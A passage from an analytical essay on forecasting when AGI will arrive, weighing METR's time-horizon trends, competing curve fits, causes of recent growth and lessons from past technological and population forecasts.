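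The critics' standards differed from one another. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and judged that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says he is confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans a system has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

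Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old sets a much stricter standard than it seems to. One failure would be enough to deny that a system is AGI, even if the system could do nearly all paid work. By that rule, AGI arrives only when critics can no longer find a failure, and no benchmark curve can show when that will be.

The quarrel resumed in November, this time over superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the proof is correct, it can't settle their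 argument, because Musk was judging AI by its greatest achievement and LeCun by a common skill it lacks.

People who think AI has arrived often complain that sceptics keep changing the standard. A friend of a Scientific American writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI systems humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, we decide it was merely mechanical.

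Some of this is surely vanity, but people can also have good reasons to change a standard. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably think that a program would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so chess stopped being good evidence of general intelligence. Either way, the standard may change again before AI reaches it. A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will pass today's favourite test may still be wrong about when people will agree that AGI has arrived.

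### Where is the ten-minute AGI?

A time horizon expresses capability in units of human work, which seems to offer a way around the problem. If AI systems can do tasks that take people an hour, perhaps they are already a "one-hour AGI", and full AGI will arrive as the horizon lengthens. In May 2025, when the best horizons were between one and two hours, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why so little work had been automated. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still write them.

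Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives three main reasons. Two are known limits of METR's measure: horizons differ widely between kinds of work, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu showed how much the kind of work matters by applying a similar analysis to chess, which gave horizons of hours or days for the programs of the early 1990s. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and working time, but its result is plainly absurd as a description of what computers could do then. By contrast, the best systems of early 2025 completed just over 40% of the simple computer tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld, while people completed about 73%, with a median time of under two minutes.

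The last reason is missing context. Ho looked through emails he had received and asked what would have stopped an AI system from answering them. It could have written a fluent reply to someone following up on an earlier conversation, but it had no record of that conversation. It also didn't know which opportunities interested him. Giving it this information might require people to record much of their daily lives, which raises privacy and engineering problems.

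He also argues that a system able to do every one-second task would not necessarily be able to run the whole economy, even though any long job consists of short steps. Much of the difficulty of a long job lies in dividing it into steps, passing the right information from one step to the next, and working out which step caused a failure.

Horizons on METR's tasks have grown enormously since Ho wrote, and AI systems now get more access to people's files and messages, but his argument allows for such improvements. He thinks METR's results are good evidence of how fast horizons grow on software tasks, but don't support the claim that AI can do most things people can do in an hour. A "ten-minute AGI" would have to do everything people can do in ten minutes, so a ten-minute horizon on one set of tasks can't show that it has arrived.

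### Speed and distance

Ho trusts the growth rate more than the level. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* had distinguished between the two in late 2024, in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had said that if you "just eyeball the rate" of improvement, AGI seems likely by 2026 or 2027. The essay accepts that progress is fast but denies that AGI must be close, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which can be very fast and still have a long way to go.

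If the line is straight, the calculation is

$$\text{time to arrival} = \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{present score}}{\text{gain per year}}.$$

A trend gives only the yearly gain in a score. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scores 167 and the best models gain about 15 points a year. A forecaster who puts AGI at 180 will expect it in about ten months, while one who puts it at 240 will expect it in almost five years. If the gain were really 12 or 18 points a year, the first date would move by only a couple of months and the second by about a year. More test results would help the forecasters agree on the gain, but not on which score marks AGI.

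Someone who trusts the trend can reply that the exact threshold matters less when progress is fast. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, correcting a threshold that was too low by a factor of 1,000 delays the forecast by only about three years and four months. This is a good reply if some time horizon does mark the arrival of AGI and the trend continues that far.

Second Thoughts questions the first condition. It imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played in a team. It follows plans that its makers wrote in advance and can't react to anyone else, so its medals are very weak evidence of how close it is to being a good tennis player. The essay suggests that AI may be similar, because researchers test it on work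 that is easy to set and mark. When the essay was written, nobody would have asked an AI system to manage a room full of eight-year-olds or sort out a failing team.

A reader objected that these examples mostly reflect what AI systems have access to. An AI system with cameras in the classroom might keep order quite well, and one that could read a team's messages might find out what was wrong. If he is right, AI systems are closer to doing some of this work than they seem. ARC-AGI-3 supports him to a degree, since it was new to AI systems in March 2026 and Astra was using fewer actions than people by September. But the benchmark has fixed rules and clear goals, unlike a classroom, so it is weak evidence about untested work.

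### Forecasting a named job

The most useful response is to forecast something narrower that people can check, instead of the date of AGI. One example is the "superhuman coder", which Ho describes as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. Some forecasts use a time horizon to estimate when it will arrive.

An ordinary job would serve equally well as a test. A forecaster could predict that, by the end of 2029, ten companies with more than 500 employees will each have run their payroll for a year without a payroll clerk, and with no more errors than before. An auditor could check this, and people who disagree about what intelligence is would accept the result. Forecasters could also measure how much payroll work AI systems already do and extend that trend, which makes the problem much more like forecasting progress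 in chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe human workers as a moving target, since people shift to other tasks once machines do the old ones cheaply. If payroll clerks in 2029 spend their days settling disputes that used to go to a manager, it becomes unclear whether AI has taken over their job. The forecaster should therefore list the tasks at the start and keep to the list. She should also distinguish what a system can do from what it is allowed to do, because a system might be able to do everything a medical researcher does years before any country permits it, if any country ever does.

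LeCun's example of driving shows how much the date of a milestone can depend on its definition. He was referring to "level 5", which means driving without human help in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reply that level 5 was irrelevant because self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers. LeCun and his critic could both be right, because cars may carry passengers without a driver in some cities many years before they can drive anywhere in any weather.

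An employer or a trade union would probably find a date for a specific job more useful than a date for AGI. But dates for payroll, coding and driving don't give a date for AGI, because somebody would still have to decide how many jobs are enough and which ones can be left out. Some people also worry about abilities that no job requires. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, are most concerned with when AI will become able to kill everyone, and nobody can safely test a forecast of that by waiting to see if it comes true.

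The most relevant narrow event may be the automation of AI research, a specific job that could affect every other kind of work. A laboratory can measure how much of its own research AI systems do and how much they speed it up. If research speeds up sharply, that will matter whether or not anyone calls the systems AGI.

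## What an exponential fit establishes

Even a forecaster who has picked a checkable event, such as the automation of payroll work, must assume that the curve will keep its shape until that event. METR's original fit looks reassuring. It is a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so a model's release date accounts for 98% of the variation in them.

An exponential fit is evidence mainly that horizons have grown exponentially so far. People tend to read two further claims into it, that the next few models will land near the line and that the line will hold for many more doublings.

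To see why, suppose that time horizons have a ceiling $C$ that nobody knows about. If $x$ is the horizon that unlimited exponential growth would produce, a standard S-curve gives

$$h = \frac{x}{1 + x/C}.$$

METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If $x$ is 12 hours and the ceiling is a working month of 167 hours, the S-curve gives 11.2 hours, only 7% less. METR's interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal the difference. If $x$ doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours after one year and 768 after two, while the S-curve reaches 61 and 137. With a ceiling that can't be detected today, the exponential forecast would therefore be about 1.6 times the S-curve's value after one year and 5.6 times after two.

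Only forecasts made before the results were in can provide evidence that the next few models will be near the line. To extrapolate many doublings ahead, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that whatever is causing the growth will last.

### The growth rate depends on where the fit begins

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three different starting years. The last two columns below project each trend forward from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

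| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | October 2033 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 | March 2031 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | August 2029 |

All three rates come from one organisation's data, yet they put the monthlong task up to 13 months apart and the 125-year task more than four years apart. (A task of 125 years sounds absurd, but some forecasters associate a length of that order with fully automated coding.)

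Starting the fit later reflects current methods better but leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up in January came from changing the test.

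Other estimates also show the doubling time getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Poleg, using METR's results file up to April 2026, reports about 188 days over the whole period and 129 since 2023. The long-run rates therefore barely changed when the strong models of early 2026 were released. Most of the recent estimates of the current doubling time are close to four months.

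The data can't determine which starting year is right for a forecast. The usual argument for starting in 2024 is that companies began training reasoning models then, so older models provide little evidence about present methods. That may well be correct, but it is an argument about causes, and a forecaster who relies on it should expect the rate to change again when the methods change.

Once the starting year is fixed, the rate is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human working times through METR's entire calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

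An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the line but doesn't change the doubling time, and even an error at one end has a limited effect on it. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about 27 months later. That is 7.6 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 40% lower, the doubling time becomes 3.9 months.

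ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. Recent horizons would then be underestimated by more than early ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

### Four shapes through the same points

Quoting a doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Moss, tests that assumption with a Bayesian model, which starts with prior probabilities and revises them using the data. Moss gave each AI model an ability score, as Nguyen and Fithian did, and tried four different curves for how ability changes over time.

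A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve bends upward, so each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. A power law can bend upward or downward, and on METR's data it bent upward. The last curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four fitted about equally well. Moss compared how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. Their forecasts for a 50% success rate are very different:

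| Shape of ability over time | One-month task | 95% interval | 125-year task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
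| Levelling off | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The three rising curves give dates that differ by ten months for the monthlong task and by two years and seven months for the 125-year task. Each curve's interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if its shape is right, so quoting the straight line's 2031 to 2033 as the full range of possible dates leaves out the larger uncertainty about which shape is right.

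The horizons in METR's January table run from about 3.5 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. Extending the trend to 125 working years takes more than 15 further doublings, so the forecast spans more than twice the range of the data.

Moss also fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's prior, so METR's data contain no information about it, although a chart of the fitted curve would still show a date.

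Members of METR's staff replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and one guessed that a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All of them fitted poorly around a visible kink in the trend, which suggests that no single smooth curve describes the whole period.

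Moss also thought that METR overstated the 80% horizon roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mixed up noise in the estimated human times with real differences in difficulty. Even with Moss's lower figures, the 125-year date comes only 10 to 20 months later, depending on the curve. Because the horizon grows so fast, a large error in its present value shifts the date less than an error in the shape of the curve.

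### A predicted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes the most developed case for an S-curve. METR had considered an S-curve and concluded that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

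The two results differ partly because METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while this fit minimises squared errors in minutes. Predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon adds only 25 to the total squared error, while missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300. The early models therefore have almost no influence on this fit, although their repeated doublings are the main evidence for exponential growth. A fit in logarithms gives a miss by a factor of two the same weight at every horizon length.

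Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the underlying language model, $r$ is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and the two $\gamma$s are constants. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves. They estimate that $b$ passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that $r$ would pass its own in June 2026.

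When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If the horizon is the product of basic ability and the reasoning boost, and each doubles every eight months, the horizon doubles every four. Once basic ability stops improving, the horizon goes back to doubling every eight months, and when reasoning stops improving too, it levels off. A series of technologies that each rise and flatten can therefore look like one exponential, if new ones keep arriving in time.

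The paper doesn't claim to have refuted METR. Its two-part curve had a lower average error than METR's exponential, but the paper notes that the curve also has more parameters, "so this comparison is not rigorous". The paper scores every curve on the data used to fit it, and accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible.

Their simple S-curve failed quickly. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, here around June 2025. Leading models from that time had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes on METR's older suite, so the ceiling should be about 200 minutes. In METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks, though the interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the newer suite. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on that suite than on the older one, but raising the ceiling by a similar proportion would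 only bring it to about five hours. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, left little doubt that the predicted ceiling was too low.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026. Both forecasts were too low by May 2026. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon every seven months gives about four hours by then, a quarter of what Mythos Preview achieved.

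There is less evidence about what happened after July, but Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential growth, at least on work that a program can check. That growth counts against a plateau in the summer of 2026, but not against the more general warning from Ge and colleagues that "if breakthroughs stop happening, then exponential progress will end". They leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether another breakthrough will come.

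### What has been pushing the line up

A forecaster who knows why a trend exists can watch its cause. For example, chip makers' order books may show a slowdown in computing power years before it appears in test results. People have proposed several causes for the trend in METR's chart and measured a few of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple account of the success rates behind each horizon. Suppose an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where minutes are measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

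$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. A system with a one-hour horizon finishes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

On this account, a long task is hard mainly because it gives more chances to fail, and doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate. The rate is about 1.2% a minute for a one-hour horizon and 0.1% for a twelve-hour one. The account also implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it.

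Recent data only loosely fit a constant failure rate. Ord's account predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's fit gives about 70 minutes. Without the model's slips on easy tasks, its 80% horizon would be just over two hours, still short of the 2.9 hours that Ord's account predicts from a 50% horizon of nine hours. Alexander Barry compared fitting methods for METR (2026) and found that a more flexible version of Ord's curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, predicted unseen results about as well as METR's usual curve. The data therefore don't show that the failure rate is constant, but it could be close to constant.

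If the account is roughly right, a forecaster still has to explain why failure rates keep halving. They may fall as training data grow. For illustration, suppose the horizon is proportional to the amount of relevant training data raised to the power 0.9. Ten times as much data each year would multiply the horizon by about eight, which is a doubling every four months. If developers could then only quadruple their data each year, the horizon would grow 3.5-fold a year and the doubling time would lengthen to nearly seven months. Nobody has established a relation like this for time horizons. With one, a forecaster could predict how the trend would change when the inputs change, which isn't possible from a fit against calendar time alone.

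Evidence about the inputs suggests that the main cause of progress has changed more than once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, discusses figures OpenAI released on how well its models predict text after only the first stage of training. GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better by this measure. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The underlying models began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

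These figures partly support the model of Ge and colleagues, in which basic ability flattens in late 2024, but their S-curve for basic ability rules out the later improvement. OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because computing power for reinforcement learning can't keep growing as quickly. Reasoning models depend on this method, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems. Suppose a company's total computing power quadruples every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 40% in one year. The computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 160-fold. Even if the company used all its computing power for reinforcement learning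 the next year, the increase would be only tenfold, and after that it would be at most fourfold a year.

So far something else seems to have compensated, at least at Anthropic, whose index scores have grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025. To find out why, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but calls that estimate very uncertain.

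METR adds that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. It also says that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so the index could exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

Larger models, reasoning and AI-assisted research have each supplied part of the growth. Optimists can take this as a sign that the trend is strong, since a new source of progress has appeared whenever an old one weakened. Sceptics can reply that three successes are few, and that each new source had to be discovered. METR told Anthropic's readers that it had seen no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress in algorithms, computing power or data. But Infobae reports that METR's view of the obstacles changed several times during the study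 and that it has no confidence in that conclusion. Since even investigators with inside access can't be sure about the next year, a curve fitted from outside gives weak grounds for a ten-year forecast.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls carelessly extending such trends the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby can double its weight in its first four months. If a 3.5-kilogram newborn kept doubling at that pace, it would weigh about 115 tonnes on its fifth birthday.

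This is a fair warning against treating a doubling time as a law of nature, but the example is persuasive because we have seen billions of babies grow up. Without that experience, we could not tell from the first few weighings when the growth would stop. Marcus names some plausible factors that could limit AI, including shortages of energy and chips, and training methods that work only where answers can be formally verified, but he gives no date for when any of them would take effect.

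### Reasoning from the task instead

Extrapolation is least reliable for tasks that AI can't yet do. For these, Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, would start from how hard the task is and what resources it should need.

His examples show how wrong a forecast based on present abilities can be. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson used experts' estimates of how far AI had come in twenty years to project that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the Harvard Business Review printed a table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

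Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%), the fraction of that work worth automating (23%) and the saving on each automated task (about 15% of total cost). The result is about the right size only if AI merely gets better and cheaper at what it could already do.

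Erdil's alternative begins with the human brain. If people can do a task, a machine should be able to learn it with about $10^{15}$ operations a second, $10^{24}$ operations of training, as much data as a person takes in, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil thinks that AI developers have all of these except the algorithm. Evolution used at most $10^{45}$ operations to find one, and he estimates that AI researchers had so far used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$.

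He assumes that the required amount is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between what researchers have spent and the upper limit. If they spend a thousand times as much by 2030, they will cover three more powers of ten out of 15 to 19. The chance of finding the algorithm in that time is therefore

$$\frac{3}{19} \text{ to } \frac{3}{15},$$

or 16% to 20%. Erdil settles on about 20%, cuts it to 10% in case the model is wrong, and then says the true figure should be considerably higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

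The calculation has the weaknesses of other estimates based on the brain. Its answer depends on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that. It also relies on a trend, since the thousandfold increase by 2030 is extrapolated from spending and chip performance. Its advantage is that Erdil extends, over five years, a quantity that companies can plan and investors can count, and states separately how he gets from that quantity to an ability that no AI system has yet shown.

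His method also predicts the order in which AI will match human abilities, which a time horizon on software tasks cannot do. People have very efficient inborn methods for seeing and moving, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, but not for science. He therefore expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at handling objects, whereas someone judging by today's job exposure might expect scientists to be among the last affected.

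### How extended trends have fared

METR's March 2025 extrapolation had time horizons doubling every seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that they grew about sixfold. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, the extrapolation reaches 16 hours in June 2027, but METR had measured a model at or above that level by May 2026. The extrapolation was right that rapid growth would continue, but its date for 16 hours was more than a year too late on a forecast of little more than two years.

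The possible acceleration that METR mentioned in 2025 turned out to be the better predictor. *METR Time Horizons* describes this acceleration as a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. Doubling at that rate for nine months gives 3.5- to 8-fold growth, and the actual growth was in the middle of that range.

The fastest available forecast is not always the best. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might mean an eight-hour horizon by August. METR put GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

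OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks allow a rough check outside METR's suite. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these numbers into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is close to METR's rate, but the horizons are much shorter than METR's.

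At 80% success, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the horizon barely grew. These figures lie well outside the task lengths OpenAI reported and shouldn't be taken literally. Still, Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. An employer who needs reliable results could therefore wait much longer than the 50% trend suggests, even if that trend holds.

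Moore's law, the most famous technological trend, stayed exponential even though its rate changed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that Moore's law held for more than 50 years, but Moore himself changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. Anyone who had extended the original rate would have been badly wrong, because doubling every year produces a 1,024-fold increase over a decade, while doubling every two years produces a 32-fold increase.

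Moore's law lasted partly because chip companies treated it as a target and invested to meet it. METR's chart may be becoming a similar target. The newspaper reports that AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores, and that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into chips and data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising. This competition and investment help sustain the trend while the money lasts, but also encourage companies to train for the kind of task METR uses.

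J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the question more systematically in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using the past costs of 66 technologies. They went back to earlier dates, made forecasts using only the data available then, and compared the results with what happened. They treat each technology as a random walk with drift, which means that its logarithm moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, made from $m$ years of past changes, has an error with variance

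$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where $K$ is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having estimated the drift from a limited record, and it grows with the square of the distance.

With seven years of data, the typical error is $1.07K$ for a forecast one year ahead and $3.7K$ for one seven years ahead. With only two years of data, these errors are $1.2K$ and $5.6K$. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 therefore makes forecasts slightly less accurate one year ahead and much less accurate seven years ahead, unless the older data describe a process that no longer exists. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. Their formula assumes that the underlying process stays the same, so it doesn't cover a trend that ends.

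### A curve that held for thirty years

On 13 November 2026, the world passed the date on which its population was supposed to become infinite. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had calculated it in a 1960 paper in Science. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that they used 24 estimates of the world's population covering about two thousand years. Their curve was

$$N(t) = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

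where $t$ is the year. Some news reports call this exponential growth, but an exponential never becomes infinite on any date. As HuffPost Greece's *Doomsday* explains, the infinity arises because the doubling time keeps getting shorter. With the exponent rounded to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8.

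Few forecasts of AI have as much data behind them, and for a long time the curve did well.

| Year | Curve | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

In the 1970s and 1980s, its forecasts were more accurate than those of most demographers. From about 1993 the actual population fell below its forecasts, and the gap has since become enormous.

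The forecast failed because population growth had begun to slow decades earlier. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. Birth rates then fell, for reasons that nobody could have found in two thousand years of population totals. By 1990 the population was growing by about 1.7% a year, enough to double it in some 42 years, while the curve required it to double in 18. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the forecast was holding up, even though the doubling time had been lengthening for more than two decades.

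The same check would help with METR's chart, but METR's measurements are noisier than a census. If the doubling time suddenly went from four months to eight, the horizon eight months later would be half of what the old line predicts. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of thirteen, so it would take several more models, and probably much of another year, to distinguish such a slowdown from noise.

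## From a fitted curve to an arrival date

A forecaster who trusts METR's measurements and assumes that growth stays exponential can calculate when AI systems will reach any time horizon she names. If the horizon is now $h$, the threshold is $H$ and the doubling time is $D$, then

$$\text{arrival date} = \text{start date} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

The table starts from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its thresholds are a working month (167 hours), a working year (2,000 hours) and 125 working years (250,000 hours). The doubling times are 89 days (METR's figure since 2024), four months (supported by most recent estimates) and seven months (from METR's original paper).

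| Threshold | Doublings needed | 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 250,000 hours | 14.3 | August 2029 | November 2030 | June 2034 |

The nine dates span almost seven and a half years, although they all use the same starting measurement. With a doubling time of four months, raising the threshold from a monthlong task to a 125-year task delays the date by three and a half years. Switching from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the date for the monthlong task by about 15 months and the date for the 125-year task by almost five years. A forecaster with a distant threshold therefore needs to know the rate much more precisely than one with a near threshold.

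The starting horizon matters less, at least within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, every date in the four-month column moves five months later, and if it is 66 hours, they move ten months earlier.

Changing the kind of task has a larger effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that on 1 March 2026 public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks whose results are easy to check, given a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. On those tasks, AI had probably passed the first threshold in the table before the forecast began.

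Naam finds the opposite for real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Each gap equals a little over five doublings, or 20 to 21 months if each doubling takes four months. That delay is modest if horizons grow as fast on real work as on benchmarks. If they grow more slowly on real work, as OpenAI's figures suggest for 80% reliability, the delay has no obvious limit.

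### Doublings that get faster

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes $D$, the following ones take $Dr$, $Dr^2$ and so on, and $n$ doublings take

$$D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

When $r$ is less than 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Infinitely many doublings then take a total time of $D/(1-r)$, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The next table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon reaches each threshold if the first doubling takes four months.

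| Threshold | $r = 0.85$ | $r = 0.92$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 2,000 hours | 19 | 23 | 30 |
| 250,000 hours | 24 | 35 | 57 |
| Infinite | 27 | 50 | Never |

The three curves reach a monthlong horizon within about three months of each other, so it would be hard to tell from measurements up to that point which curve is right. But they reach the 125-year horizon almost three years apart. If $r$ is 0.85, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because the horizon grows from one working year to infinity in only eight months.

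The formula for the infinite horizon contains neither the threshold nor the present horizon. A system limited to 12-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can do 12-hour tasks, if $D$ and $r$ are the same. A forecast of this kind therefore depends almost entirely on $D$ and $r$, and nobody has measured $r$ with any precision. Von Foerster's population curve also became infinite on a fixed date, and it fitted the past well for decades.

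### Does AGI need an infinite horizon?

The most developed forecast that uses faster-than-exponential growth comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues for such growth mainly on theoretical grounds. Eventually, the argument goes, AI systems will outperform people at tasks of every length. The success rate of such a system stays at or above the chosen level however long the task, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so at some point growth must become faster than exponential.

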